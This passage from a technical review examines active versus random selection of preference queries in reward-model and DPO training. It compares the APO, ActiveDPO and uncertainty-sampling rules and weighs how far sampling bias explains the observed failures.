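With the true parameters $\theta^\star$, the better response has an advantage of $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. But if the random labels miss the rare prompt and people always pick the better response, the best fit of the allowed size is $(\alpha,0)$. This puts all the weight on the first feature, so the model chooses the wrong response to the rare prompt. With $T$ labels and a suitable $\alpha$, this happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$, which is 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels.

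APO, the active rule from Das and colleagues, picks the query whose features differ most from those it has already covered, so after one common prompt it would pick the rare one. They prove that the gap between APO's policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The version published in 2025 adds a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case.

How badly random sampling fails depends on how loss is measured. Das and colleagues measure the largest loss on any single prompt, which is about 9.2 points here. If all 10,000 prompts are equally common in use, the average loss is less than 0.001 points, and the model chooses correctly on 9,999 of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises Das and colleagues' measure for considering only the worst prompt. Using the largest loss makes sense if the rare prompt is a medical emergency, but not if it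 is harmless.

APO also did well in experiments. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 250 actively chosen comparisons was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random ones. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its policy beat the one from random sampling 60% to 40%. For the dialogue test, however, Das and colleagues deliberately built a pool with many near-ties. Pairs with a reward difference below 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the data it came from. The test set came from held-out data without this adjustment, so even random samples from the pool did not represent it. Active selection may have won partly by undoing that mismatch.

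*ActiveDPO* reports that its selection rule beat random selection with three language models, on Reddit summaries and on long answers to questions. In each round, the rule picked 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the results don't show whether people would agree with those scores. According to the paper, different selection rules should perform more similarly when the data are very noisy or the model is larger.

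The same experiments included a rule based on reward gaps, closely related to the one Oh and colleagues used, and it did worse than random selection with Llama-2. *ActiveDPO* suggests that as the reward estimates improve, the pairs with the largest predicted gaps are increasingly ones the model already gets right. A different rule succeeded with the same model and procedure, so the pool can't have been so informative that selection couldn't help. The second stage of the rule is therefore a plausible cause of the losses with the GPT-5 judges too.

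*ActiveDPO* also describes a test that comes close to isolating sampling bias. The paper's selection rule scores pairs by the size of their gradients, which depends on response length. Scaling every gradient to the same size improved results on the long answers but made little difference on the Reddit summaries, whose lengths vary less. This would be expected if a skew towards certain lengths had done the harm. But scaling also changes other aspects of the selection, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the original rule favoured short or long responses.

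*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports gains over random sampling on Anthropic's data across 50 runs. Its practical rule picks the query that maximises

$$D(q)-|\hat r(q)|$$

where $\hat r(q)$ is the estimated reward difference and $D(q)$ is the margin of error around it. A query scores highly if the model is unsure which response is better and further labels could settle the matter. When the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses, the results again favoured this rule, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

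The ranking of the other rules changed as labels accumulated. D-optimality did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the new rule. Stopping a trial early could therefore lead researchers to reject a rule that would have done well with more labels.

In a simulation in the same paper, uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than every other method, including random sampling. The pool had 60 easy pairs, whose features differed along many directions, and 40 hard pairs, which nearly all differed along the same direction. The features of the hard pairs also differed much less, so a label on a typical easy pair carried almost 40 times as much information. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs because their predicted outcomes were closest to 50/50, which left the model unsure about many easy pairs.

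### Where sampling bias was the cause

The simulation is the clearest case because the paper traced the problem to directions that the selection rule had neglected. The model was correct, so more labels in those directions would have fixed the lack of precision. Hu and colleagues also give strong evidence, since choosing queries from the policy's recent behaviour improved results with the same number of labels. The Pong failure supports the same conclusion, though it came from the timing of the queries. The length effect in *ActiveDPO* is weaker evidence.

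Sampling bias could explain other failures, but it hasn't been shown to be the cause. On the tasks where Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule did harm, it may have selected irrelevant behaviour, but they did not check. The losses with the GPT-5 judges could come from the mix of prompts or the choice of pairs. When Lowell and colleagues' successor models did worse trained on texts selected by another model than on random ones, the selected texts may have been unrepresentative or uninformative for the new model.

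Gleave and Irving's result is evidence against sampling bias as the main cause, because they directly measured a different weakness and found no significant loss on the ordinary test set. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, selecting by expected information gain alone gave no benefit, but adding a term for variety did, which suggests that redundant batches were the problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* kept the mix of prompts fixed, and training on the most uncertain response pairs still produced poor policies, so an unrepresentative mix of prompts can't be the reason. When Farquhar and colleagues used weights to correct the sampling bias in their neural networks' training loss, the networks became slightly less accurate.
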